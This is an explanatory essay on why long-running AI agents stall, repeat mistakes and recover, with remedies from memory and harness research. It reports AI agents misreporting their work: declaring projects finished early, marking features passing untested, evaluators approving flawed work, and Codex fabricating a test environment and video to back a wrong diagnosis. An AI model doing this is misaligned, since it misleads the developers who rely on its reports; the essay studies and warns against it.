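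Newer models seem to stay on task better. By the end of 2025, GPT-5.2 had not repeated o3's habit of abandoning goals to work on spreadsheets. Claude Opus 4.5 built 18 exhibits for a digital museum, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet built eight. AI Digest's *Village Echoes* reports that the agents collected more than 50 real sign-ups for an event in June 2026. Two days before the 2025 event, they had found eight.

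Some of the later work is still hard to judge. In autumn 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro was writing a poetry collection, which passed 4,400 poems by November 6. Claude Opus 4.8 published the poems and repeatedly caught duplicate titles, and Gemini rewrote one poem at least 23 times. Gemini's goal was to write, and the collection grew every day, so it never stalled by a simple count, but someone would have to read the poems to tell whether it was still making progress.

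## Long software projects: repeated fixes, stale notes and early claims of success

A *coding agent* is a language model that reads and edits a project's files and types commands, such as the one that starts the program. Coding agents get stuck too, although software should be one of the easier places for an agent to notice that it is stuck. Anyone can run a program and see whether it works, whereas someone would have to read Gemini's poems to know whether they were getting better. After each command, the agent also sees what the computer printed, which is often an error message pointing to the faulty line. Researchers have begun to count the ways coding agents get stuck.

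### How often coding agents repeat themselves

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, attempted 89 tasks in three harnesses, and 1,184 runs failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for each run, and two people checked the drafts against the full record.

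The labels mark three moments in a failed run. The *decisive error* is the mistake that determined the result. *Lock-in* is the point after which the agent never got back on course. The last label marks the first visible sign that something was wrong. Half of the failed runs had reached the decisive error by step 7, lock-in by about step 12 and the first visible sign by about step 16. In many runs, the agent had therefore built several steps on a mistake before it saw any evidence of one. Lock-in is judged in hindsight and means only that the agent didn't recover, since nobody can show that it couldn't have.

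In 82% of the failed runs the agent carried on regardless, for example by repairing the wrong problem or repeating a strategy that had failed. Agents responded to error signals in 92% of the successful runs but only 37% of the failed ones. Ignoring errors probably causes failures, but easy tasks may also produce clearer errors, which may explain some of the gap. All seven models are now old, and the runs averaged about 35 steps, so these stalls were much shorter than the weeks Opus 4.5 spent in Silph Co.

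Other studies define repetition differently, which makes their rates hard to compare. In *SWE-Trail* (2026), 44% to 48% of file reads were of files the agent had already read in the same run. That count includes rereading a file after changing it, which careful programmers also do, so not all of it resembles Claude running back to a familiar ladder. *Wink* (2026) uses a stricter definition. It reviewed hundreds of runs that users of a programming tool had marked with a dislike. Its signs of an infinite loop include taking the same or a similar action three or more times in a row and repeatedly editing one file. It also found *specification drift*, in which the agent departs from what the user asked for. Because users had disliked all of these runs, the sample can't show how common loops are in ordinary use.

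The length of a run is an unreliable sign that an agent is stuck. Stuck agents do keep going, and *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) cites one study in which failed runs were 12% to 82% longer than successful ones, and another, by Bouzenia and Pradel, that found repeated cycles of actions in failed runs. But *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that the relationship between length and success reversed depending on whether the comparison controlled for the agent or for task difficulty. Hard tasks take more steps and fail more often, so failed runs can be longer even if no agent went in circles. An agent may also take longer because it is checking its work.

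The order in which agents worked was a more reliable sign of success. Agents that read the relevant code before editing it and tested it afterwards succeeded more often. Each agent tended to keep the same strategy whether the task was easy or hard.

Some harnesses now detect loops automatically. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a "doom-loop" detector that developers added after watching agents repeatedly try to read a file that didn't exist. The harness turns each action and its inputs into a short code and compares it with the codes of the last 20 actions. If an action keeps recurring, the harness warns the agent, then pauses and asks the user whether to continue. This catches exact repetition within three attempts, but it would miss an agent that keeps trying slightly different versions of the same bad fix, because each version would produce a new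 code. The detector in *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) also checks results, and when a repeated command fails in the same way, the harness points this out and tells the model to do something else.

Enough recordings exist for a better count of loops. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) draws on 143,209 complete runs. Applying one definition of a loop to a collection like that would show whether newer models loop less.

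### What developers saw in longer runs

Some developers have described projects that ran for hours, days or weeks. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) discusses what goes wrong when Claude Opus 4.5 has to build a copy of the claude.ai website over many context windows. In 2026 Anthropic published a follow-up about building larger applications. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, published by the coding start-up Cursor in January 2026, reports on hundreds of agents working on shared projects. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026), by Martin and four colleagues, describes the largest team, 1,000 agents working on a mathematical proof.

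| Failure | Where it happened | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Attempting everything at once and running out of context halfway | Opus 4.5, website | One feature at a time, a progress file and a history of saved versions |
| Seeing earlier progress and declaring the project finished | Opus 4.5, website | A list of more than 200 features, all marked as failing at the start |
| Wrapping up early when the context seemed nearly full | Sonnet 4.5, applications | A fresh session with a written handover |
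| Praising its own mediocre work | Claude, web design and applications | A separate agent that judges the work |
| Avoiding hard tasks and making small, safe changes | Cursor's agents, when all had equal rank | Planners that create tasks and workers that complete them |
| Drift and tunnel vision | Cursor's agents | A judge at the end of each cycle, then a fresh start |
| Losing track of the state of the project | Early attempts at the proof | A shared record of what is finished and what is ready to start |

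The early claim that the website was finished resembles Claude 3.7 Sonnet's belief that it had cleared Mt. Moon, but it did not depend on a false note. In a new session, the model saw many working features and concluded that the job was done. Inspecting the website more carefully would not have helped, because features nobody has started leave no trace in it, but the feature list shows which ones are missing.

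The agent still decides when to change a feature's mark from failing to passing. According to ericfode's summary, also called *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, agents often made this change without checking that the feature worked from start to finish. The remedy, according to ZenML's case study of the same work, was to give Claude a tool for testing the website in a browser.

Lin also found that Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and take shortcuts in long software projects, while GPT-5.2 stayed focused for longer. In Pokémon, by contrast, Opus 4.5 kept searching Silph Co. The harness probably explains some of the difference, because the model had to act at every step in Pokémon, whereas a coding agent can say it has finished and hand control back.

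Fresh sessions helped with several of these failures. Anthropic uses the term *context anxiety* for the habit of hurrying to finish near a supposed context limit. Like "panic", the term describes only behaviour. Summarising the history wasn't enough to stop the habit in Sonnet 4.5, but starting a new session with a handover file was. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't have the problem, so the developer dropped the fresh sessions and went back to summaries, though Cursor still needed fresh sessions.

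A fresh session can remove only the errors in the old context. Errors in the code or the handover file remain, and the handover may leave out something important. It is also hard to say how much the fresh sessions helped, because the developers were changing prompts, models and harnesses at the same time. These accounts are weaker evidence than controlled tests of memory tools.

Cursor's first design shows how a team of agents can stall while its members are busy. The agents had equal rank and claimed tasks in a shared file, which only one agent could change at a time. Some held the file for too long or failed to release it, and 20 agents did about as much work as two or three. After Cursor fixed the waiting, the agents avoided difficult tasks. They kept making changes, but the project made no progress for long periods.

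The agents, divided into planners and workers, wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week. The line count is weak evidence of progress, as were o3's 856 spreadsheet rows. *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Cursor's chief executive as saying the browser "kind of works".

Stopping early was still a problem in November 2026. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026) reports a talk by Clement Pang, who develops software for running many agents. Pang said that models often stop because they think they are done. His software notifies the agent when finishing one task has made another possible, and the agent then usually continues.

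### One bug, several fixes

The developer Christopher Meiklejohn built a music app with Claude, and one bug in it kept coming back (*Memory Isn't Learning*, 2026). The post describes one person's experience in detail but doesn't name the Claude model.

The app was supposed to check every minute whether a scheduled concert had begun and, if so, mark it as live. Claude's code expected dates in the form 2026-03-21, but the software that connected the app to the database supplied 2026-03-21T00:00:00Z. The app couldn't read this, so it logged an error each time and ran for 24 hours without marking any concert as live. The test plan included a check with a real concert, but nobody had done it.

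An emergency fix converted the dates to plain text. The next day Claude wrote a companion feature that marked concerts as over. The same change repeated the original mistake in the new feature and removed the emergency fix from the first one. A second repair eight minutes later changed how both features read dates, but it left a piece of the emergency fix in the first feature. The two fixes clashed and concerts again stopped going live, which Meiklejohn noticed after two days.

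The next repair removed the leftover piece and added four tests. Each test put a concert into a real database, ran the feature and checked whether the concert's status had changed. The post introduces this as a bug that happened five times, but numbers the last of these failures as the fourth.

Claude wrongly believed that dates arrived in the short format. The log contained evidence against this from the first minute, but nobody checked it. The code relied on the same assumption, and Claude used that code as a pattern for the next feature. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* warns developers that Claude follows the patterns it finds in a project. A wrong line of code can therefore mislead Claude as a corrupted note would, even when the notes are accurate.

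The notes didn't help much either. After the second failure, Meiklejohn added a rule to check how code behaves when it runs, but the first feature was soon failing again. The file of rules grew past 500 lines. One rule required Claude to try a fundamentally different approach after two failures, because Claude had once tried the same broken fix eleven times in a row.

Meiklejohn concludes that Claude's memory prevented no mistakes, but this is hard to know because a mistake that a note prevents leaves no trace. The post also conflates missing notes with ignored ones. When Claude skipped the tests before publishing a later fix, it had no saved note about having skipped them before. Better record-keeping can address missing notes, but if Claude ignores a note, something has to block the action, such as a setting that rejects untested code.

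A wrong diagnosis in the notes could have made the bug last longer. The server had also lacked time-zone data on the first night, a real but separate fault. Suppose Claude had written only, "Concerts did not go live because time-zone data was missing. Fixed." When concerts fail again, the next session checks the time-zone data, which is fine. It then writes a test that gives the feature the date 2026-03-21. The test passes because the code expects this format, and Claude notes that it has tested date handling. The session after that has two reasons to look for the cause elsewhere. A test that saved a concert in the real database and read it back would have failed immediately.

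### What software offers that a cave does not

In that example, the agent can run a test against the real database at any time, and the result doesn't depend on what the agent believes. Nothing in Mt. Moon provided such a check. Once someone has written the test, every later session can run it in seconds, including sessions that know nothing about the original bug.

Programmers also keep a *version history*, usually with a program called Git, which stores every saved version of the project with a short description of what changed. With one, Claude could have recovered the notes it deleted in Mt. Moon. A version history also lets programmers find the change that caused a bug. If version 0 works and version 1,000 doesn't, the programmer tests version 500. If that works, the fault came later, so the programmer tests version 750 next. Each test halves the number of changes that could be at fault,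 so finding the faulty one among 1,000 takes about 10 tests. A Pokémon agent has no comparable way to find which of its last 1,000 steps gave it a false idea.

Fresh sessions are more useful in software than in Pokémon. When a Pokémon harness clears the context, the model sees one screen of the game and has to rely on its notes for the rest. A new coding session can check its notes against the project by reading the code, running the tests and looking through the history. A second agent can use the same evidence to review the first agent's work. Anthropic recommends this because a reviewer with a fresh context isn't influenced by the first agent's reasoning. In Wroblewski's notes, Pang says that reviewers who hadn't seen the discussion regularly spotted an option the original agent hadn't considered.

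All of this helps only if the agent uses it. Claude removed the twelve-hour-old emergency fix from Meiklejohn's app even though the app's history contained it.

### How far exact checking goes

Computers can check mathematical proofs more strictly than any other kind of work. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents rewrote a simplified version of the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic announced in September that the agents had written 13 million lines in 11 days. They ran on an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1.

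The first attempts failed even though the agents had Lean from the start. After some early success, they lost track of the project. *Prove2Me* (2026), from DAPLab at Columbia University, adds that the agents forgot which results depended on which and did the same work twice. They could use Lean to check whether a proof was right, but not to find out which theorem the team needed next.

The team started making progress again when it moved to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of the whole project. The graph links each theorem to the smaller ones it depends on, so an agent can look up what to prove next. The platform marks a theorem as proved only after Lean accepts its proof, so an agent can't complete one just by claiming to have proved it.

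An agent using Lean also can't tell from failed attempts alone that a statement is false, because attempts to prove a very hard true theorem fail in the same way. It could keep trying for as long as Gemini looked for the Tea. To prevent this, other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a log of the run, gives an example from the last day. One agent approved a false statement because it had reasoned through a case without doing the calculation. Another agent did the calculation and found a counterexample before anyone had started on a proof.

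At 10:10 on the morning of day 9, an agent found a false statement. The team corrected it and had proved that whole branch of the project by 12:54. Claude chose most of the excerpts in the log, so longer stalls may be missing.

The agents were also careful about saying they had finished. When the platform marked the theorem as proved, one of them told the staff to call it "proved on prove2me" until someone had rechecked it. The platform had checked each piece separately, so the pieces might still not fit together. The next morning the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform, and the day after that it built them as a single project. An independently written checker also accepted the proof. These extra checks were sensible, because Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reported a bug, since fixed, that let Lean accept a bogus proof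 of the same theorem.

Two months later, 1,000 agents running an early version of Fable 5.2 did the job again in 28.7 hours, without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them. They used an ordinary database to claim tasks and share notes. One agent led the team, and the harness sent it 19 reminders of the time left, each encouraging it to keep going. Martin calls this a toy experiment. The agents started with 47 results from the first proof and a list of 59 milestones toward the theorem, so part of the planning was already done. The experiment still suggests that agents may not need a platform built for mathematics, provided they have a shared record and an exact way to check their work.

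A correct proof can still be poor software. In Claude's own assessment, about two in five of the theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. A single update of Lean and its mathematical library forced changes to 26% of the proof files. Lean doesn't check for these problems, and the agents' goal was only to prove the theorem.

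### When the tests are missing or check the wrong thing

Most software has no exact definition of success. In one of Anthropic's experiments, Opus 4.5 worked alone on a program for making simple video games. The result looked reasonable until the developer tried to play a game. The characters appeared but didn't respond to the controls, and nothing visible in the program showed why.

The developer then gave the same request to a team of three agents. One planned the program, another wrote it and an evaluator clicked through it as a user would. Before each stage, the writer and the evaluator agreed on what would count as finished, which for one stage meant 27 criteria. This version cost more than 20 times as much but produced a playable game, though a wall in one level was too high to jump over.

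At first, the evaluator found real problems but dismissed them as unimportant and approved the program. The supervisor in Anthropic's shop had a similar weakness. It took several rounds of new instructions to make the evaluator strict enough to be useful. With Opus 4.6, it was no longer worth the cost on easier tasks, because the writer could do them reliably alone.

Tests can also pass when a feature doesn't work for users. In Meiklejohn's app, tapping an album in the search results did nothing. The automatic tests checked the data the server sent back, which was correct, but no test tapped anything. Claude found the cause in about 90 seconds once users had complained, and the fix was to delete one word in two places. *Babysitting the Agent* (Meiklejohn, May 2026) describes the same routine with almost every piece of work. The agent ran a few quick checks and announced that it was done,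 and Meiklejohn then clicked around until something failed.

A test may prove nothing if the agent wrote it itself. Luu's *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes asking OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5 or 5.1, to find the change that had introduced a bug in a user interface. The project had no tests for it, so repeatedly halving the list of suspect changes wouldn't work. Codex named several wrong changes, then a plausible one, which it said it had confirmed with a test. It also produced a video of the feature working before the change and failing after it. Luu tried both versions by hand and found that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to produce the failure. The next change Codex named was the right one, and Luu thought it had still saved a lot of time.

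This was worse than having no test, because the video looked like independent evidence for Codex's wrong diagnosis. If Luu had accepted the video and put the diagnosis in the project's notes, a later session would have had little reason to recheck it.

Developers have responded by giving agents less control over the evidence of success. In its training course, Anthropic tells developers to have Claude run the tests and paste in the output before it reports a task complete, and to stop it from editing the test files while it fixes a bug. According to VentureBeat, Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can use a separate evaluator to decide whether a goal has been met. These measures make false claims of success harder, but they can't fill gaps in the tests.

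In spring 2026, changes to Claude Code's harness made it worse at coding with Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Users complained, but Anthropic's evaluations didn't reproduce the problem at first. Someone using Claude Code in those weeks could easily have blamed the model for a failure the harness caused.

Long projects go best when something already exists to compare the result with. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the new models helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. A migration rewrites a working program in another language or framework, so engineers can check the new version against the old one. But after Cursor's agents spent more than three weeks moving its editor to a different framework, Lin said the new code still needed careful review, even though it had passed the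 early tests.

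## Experiments on why agents repeat themselves and what frees them

Most of the stalls described so far happened once, to one agent, in a harness that kept changing. In many of them, the agent seems to have been copying its own earlier mistakes. To test this, researchers can give a model the same task several times and change only what it sees of its past.

### Errors the model can see

Sinha, Arun and colleagues did this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) with a task that requires no planning. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn, it gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

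The models also became less accurate on each turn as a run went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with prepared ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were right, accuracy was lower than at the start, so a long context did some harm by itself. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the paper calls *self-conditioning*. This may happen because language models learn largely by predicting how a text continues, and a list of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

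Larger models coped better with long histories, but errors in the history still affected them. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but did worse when it contained mistakes. Planted errors had no effect on Qwen3 models when they reasoned before answering, even if every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer to the earlier answers.

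Reasoning did not keep the Pokémon players from repeating themselves in the same way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro both reasoned before they acted, yet they repeated themselves for days. The difference may be that in the adding task all the words stay in the context, so a model can ignore its old totals and add everything up again. Claude could not tell from the current screen which parts of Mt. Moon it had already crossed, so it had to rely on what it had written.

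Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in failed runs from three more realistic benchmarks. They estimated that something similar happened in 48% of the failures in ALFWorld (household chores in a text world), 33% in WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 20% in GAIA (questions for a general assistant with tools). These figures are rough because the researchers judged from written descriptions whether one mistake had led to the next.

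### Errors the agent has stored

A model can also copy mistakes from its files. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested one agent that answered questions about hospital records, one that planned a car's path and one that identified network attacks. Before each task, the agent retrieved one to four similar past tasks, with its answers, to use as examples. Each agent always started with the same 100 or 180 examples in memory, and the researchers varied what it added to them.

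| What the agent added to its memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every answer | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Answers that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Answers that matched the known solution | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's answer resembled the stored answer. This helped when the stored answer was right, but when it was wrong, the agent copied the mistake and saved the result, which gave it one more bad example to copy later. An agent that saved everything scored lowest, even though it had the most examples to choose from.

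The best filter compared each answer with the correct one, which an agent exploring a cave in a game doesn't have. Using a language model to judge the answers worked less well, and in the driving task it was worse than adding no new records. Deleting old records that the agent rarely retrieved and those that had led to poor answers also helped. Together, selective adding and deleting raised success by an average of about 10 percentage points compared with letting the memory grow. Most of these tests used GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 copied stored answers in a similar way.

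In October 2026, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou followed this up with three newer models in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. They distinguished between records of what an agent did and rules it inferred from those records. A false rule can come back after someone deletes it. Suppose an agent doing household chores writes that the fridge is never worth opening, and then leaves the fridge shut for ten tasks. If someone deletes the rule, the agent may later look through the records of those tasks for lessons, find that it never got anything from a fridge, and write the rule again.

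In the most direct test, the agent wrote itself guidance for a task and then either discarded it or stored it for later tasks.

| Model and benchmark | Success when discarding guidance | Success when storing it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, household chores | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household chores | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

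This is good evidence that stored guidance can do harm. The evidence that deleted errors regenerate is weaker, since Wang and colleagues found only an association between earlier and later suspect rules. The harm also depended on the model. Llama's success rate on the chores fell from 29.3% without stored experience to 7.2% with ExpeL, an existing method that stores lessons from past runs. The same method raised Qwen's success rate from 70.4% to 88.0%. Better models may write better rules, which would fit the improvement in Claude's notes between 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4.6. None of the three models tested was among the leading models of late 2026. Repeating the planted-error experiment on leading models would show whether they still have either weakness.

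### How long should a stall last?

A simple calculation is useful mainly because the way it fails is informative. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets *t* steps in a row right with probability *p*ᵗ. At 99% accuracy, the chance of 100 correct steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance falls to one half after ln 0.5 / ln *p* steps, or about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. A gain of less than one percentage point therefore makes the task a model can complete half the time about ten times longer.

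This treats any error as the end of the task. In *Pokémon Red* a wrong step usually does little harm, so the chance of getting out of a stall matters more. If every step has the same chance *q* of ending the stall, the stall lasts 1/*q* steps on average. Opus 4.5 spent about 50,000 steps in Silph Co., which corresponds to a *q* of about 1 in 50,000. This estimate is rough, because a single stall of that length is consistent with an average anywhere from about 14,000 to two million steps.

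The chance was probably not the same at every step, however. Opus 4.5 believed that items on the ground were worthless, and this made it likely to walk past the Card Key each time. In a simplified case, an agent never picks up the key while it holds this belief, and has a 1% chance per step of finding the key once it has dropped it. If it takes 49,900 steps on average to drop the belief, the stall lasts 50,000. Making the agent twice as good at searching would save only 50 of them. (Opus 4.5 was luckier than this agent, since it picked up the key without changing its mind about items.)

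A stored belief also breaks the assumption that steps are independent. If they were, 500 failures would not change the chance of failure at step 501. But when one belief causes all the failures, each failure is a sign that the agent still holds it. Suppose half of all stalls are ordinary, with a 1% chance of ending at each step, and half come from a stored belief, with a 0.002% chance of ending at each step. The average stall then lasts about 25,000 steps. After 500 steps, fewer than 1% of the ordinary stalls are left, so nearly all remaining stalls come from a belief, and they will last almost 50,000 more steps on average.

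The longer an agent has been stuck, the stronger the case for intervening, and a harness can count steps without any knowledge of the game. Self-conditioning and in-context locking also keep an agent's errors from being independent. With self-conditioning, each error makes the next more likely, and with in-context locking, the agent keeps to its first assumptions.

### Changing what the agent reads

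Researchers have tested several ways to free a stuck agent or keep it from getting stuck. Most of these tests measured success on tasks far shorter than the stalls in Pokémon.

| Remedy | Patterns it addresses | Main cost | Tested outside games? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing or shortening context | Failure to change strategy, false beliefs held only in context | Facts that the notes leave out | Yes, in sums and coding |
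| Filtering or discarding stored guidance | Corrupted notes, stored false beliefs | A reliable judge, or working the guidance out again | Yes, in hospital records, driving and shopping |
| Reminders from a memory agent | Failure to change strategy, neglect of correct notes | An extra model call at each check | Yes, in command-line tasks and customer service |
| Forced exploration | Navigation loops, failure to change strategy | Wasted steps when the agent was already right | Partly, in shopping and simulated experiments |
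| Advice from another model | Persistent false beliefs, goal fixation | A capable adviser, and a less clear test of the player | Yes, in customer service |

In the adding task, Sinha and colleagues removed all but the most recent turns from the context. The fewer turns they kept, the longer the models stayed accurate. Removing old turns suits a running total because the model needs only the last total and the next word. An agent in a game may need something it saw 2,000 steps ago, so it would have to write that down before the turn is removed.

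Clearing the context can also save money by reducing token use. When Luo and colleagues had GLM-4.5 clear its conversation and reread its notes, its longest runs in the grid of letters averaged about 67,000 tokens instead of 97,000, with slightly more tool calls. In the genetics laboratory, token use hardly changed, but the agent made 23% more tool calls.

But the vending agents' breakdowns did not closely match when their context windows filled up. Clearing the window also does not remove errors already saved in an agent's notes or, when a new coding session starts, in the code.

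Asking models to check themselves was less effective. Sinha and colleagues told models to verify the last total before each new addition and to recalculate the whole sum if necessary. Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the checking filled their context and their accuracy then collapsed sooner. Qwen3's reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors while rechecking.

*More Memory, Worse Agents* addresses the problem with stored guidance by keeping records of past runs and discarding the rules. For each new task, the agent retrieves similar past runs and either uses them directly or writes temporary guidance from them. Across three models and three benchmarks, this agent succeeded at 59.9% of tasks, compared with 53.5% for agents that kept only records and 49.0% for agents that kept only rules. It also made the fewest model calls on average, partly because it finished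 some tasks in fewer steps.

This can't remove every error, since a run that followed bad guidance stays in the records. It may also be harder to use in a long game. The agents in these tests had many short runs to compare, each of which ended in clear success or failure, while Opus 4.5 had one run of more than 200,000 steps and would have had to decide which parts to reread.

### Reminders from a second model

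Claude once noted that a wall in Mt. Moon had no way through and then kept testing it. In *Remember When It Matters*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this kind of failure *behavioral state decay*, in which information stops influencing an agent's actions even though it may still be in the context. Their remedy is a separate memory agent that works alongside the player.

At each check, the memory agent reads the task, the last eight messages and its own store of entries. Some entries are facts, such as a requirement or a file's location, and others describe what the player tried and what happened. The memory agent updates the store, then either sends the player a short reminder or sends nothing. Its instructions discourage general strategic advice. The player sees the reminder only at its next step.

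The researchers tested this on 85 tasks from Terminal-Bench and 278 simulated customer-service conversations from τ²-Bench. Claude Opus 4.6 was the memory agent throughout.

| Player | Terminal-Bench, alone | Terminal-Bench, with reminders | Customer service, alone | Customer service, with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.6% | 45.9% | 55.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.5% | 45.9% | 66.2% | 68.7% |

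In one programming task, the player repeatedly failed to edit a file. The memory agent had recorded the failures and eventually gave the player a workaround. In a customer-service case, a passenger claimed to have Gold status, although the airline's records listed a regular member. The player paid compensation on the passenger's word when it had no reminders, but relied on the records when it had them. A similar reminder could have helped Claude in Mt. Moon, when the game's label for Claude's location contradicted its notes.

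Sonnet gained seven tasks on Terminal-Bench, but Opus 4.6 gained only two, which could easily be chance. Sonnet also had a more capable model monitoring it, so some of its improvement may have come from that model's judgement rather than from the stored entries. Comparing several versions on customer service helps separate these two effects.

| Help given to Sonnet 4.5 | Airline | Shop | Phone company | All conversations |
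|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 49.1% | 55.3% | 55.0% |
| Reminders from memory, with the option of silence | 78.0% | 57.0% | 57.9% | 61.2% |
| A reminder at every step | 72.0% | 58.8% | 59.6% | 61.5% |
| All the stored entries at every step | 74.0% | 52.6% | 57.9% | 58.6% |
| Advice from Opus 4.6 without a memory | 62.0% | 54.4% | 66.7% | 60.8% |

Advice without a memory produced nearly all of the overall gain, although it made the player worse at the airline tasks. Adding the memory made the help more consistent across the three businesses. Showing the player every entry helped less overall than choosing one, which suggests that a larger notes file would not have been enough. Staying silent made little difference to the overall score.

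In these tests the memory agent ran at every step, which added at least one call to a leading model each time. Over a stall as long as the one in Silph Co., that would be 50,000 extra calls. Wu and colleagues suggest calling the memory agent only after events such as errors or repeated commands. A set number of steps without progress could also trigger it.

A smaller model can serve as the memory agent, but it needs training. Before training, Qwen3.5-27B lowered a larger Qwen player's average score on a set of command-line tasks from 0.709 to 0.693. After training, it raised the score to 0.734. The player then solved about 35 tasks instead of 32 on Terminal-Bench, which the researchers had not used for training.

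A memory agent can also be wrong. Opus 4.6 sometimes passed on a guess too confidently, much as the critic in Mt. Moon confidently told Claude that it had cleared the cave. Someone could test how well a memory agent recovers from its own errors by planting a false entry in its store and measuring how long the agent takes to remove it.

### Forcing the agent to explore

An agent can also get out of a stall by trying something it currently considers unpromising. The method in *More Memory, Worse Agents* does this mildly. It has four strategies for using past runs, such as imitating successes or analysing failures, and scores each by its results in similar tasks. It then adds a bonus proportional to √(ln *N* / *n*), where *N* is the number of similar attempts retrieved and *n* is how many of them used that strategy. With ten attempts, a strategy tried once gets more than twice the bonus of one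 tried five times.

In tests with Qwen3-Coder-Next, this selector did better than both a fixed form of guidance and a random choice. Random choice also explores a lot, so exploring probably helps most when the agent keeps track of what has worked. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bonus. The selector also only chooses how to use past experience, not where to walk or which theory to test.

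Requiring models to keep experimenting for a fixed number of steps had mixed results in UltraHorizon. When Qwen3-235B could decide when to stop in the letter-sequence task, it made about 25 tool calls instead of 99 and scored 6.44 points lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, scored about four points higher in the grid and the genetics laboratory when it could decide when to stop. Luo and colleagues suggest that the fixed number of steps had been too small for Gemini. But in the laboratory Gemini made 69 tool calls with the fixed number of steps and only 33 without it, so more exploration can't explain its improvement there.

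A harness could force variety more directly, for example by blocking any action the agent has repeated many times in the same place. This might have got Opus 4.5 to step on the arrows in the Rocket Hideout. It would have helped less with Gemini's search for the Tea, because Gemini could have searched a new building each time. It could also hurt in Victory Road, where Opus 4.7 had to keep pushing a boulder in the same direction.

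### Advice from another model, and the Jev run

In September 2026, a program called Jev finished *Pokémon Red* in under a week. Downing (2026) reports in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* that Jev is not a language model and picks from a list of choices. When Jev got stuck, advice from Claude Opus 5 helped it continue.

*Jev Plays Pokémon Red*, developer Christian Mathiesen's website for the run, says that Jev knew where to go next only because it had a guide. The site also advertises an assistant that guides users through software, so the emphasis on the guide suits the product.

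In this run, a player got past dead ends with another model's help, but the run is weak evidence about what frees a stuck language model. If Jev only chose from a list, it couldn't write itself a false note as Claude did, and someone else had to supply the list. If the guide was a walkthrough, it would also have spared Jev much of the planning that Claude got stuck on at Bill's house and Gemini at the thirsty guard. Finishing in under a week therefore doesn't show that Jev plans better than the models that took months.

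How much credit Claude deserves depends on how often it stepped in and what it said. Telling Jev to try another floor leaves Jev most of the puzzle to solve, whereas naming the tile where the Card Key lies solves it. The source code is public, so someone could save the game at each dead end and restart it several times under each of three conditions: no coach, a coach that says only that Jev is stuck, and Claude's full advice. The same test would be more informative with a language model as the player. If the player got unstuck about as often when told only that it was stuck as when given full advice, it could already solve the puzzle and had only failed to notice that its approach wasn't working.
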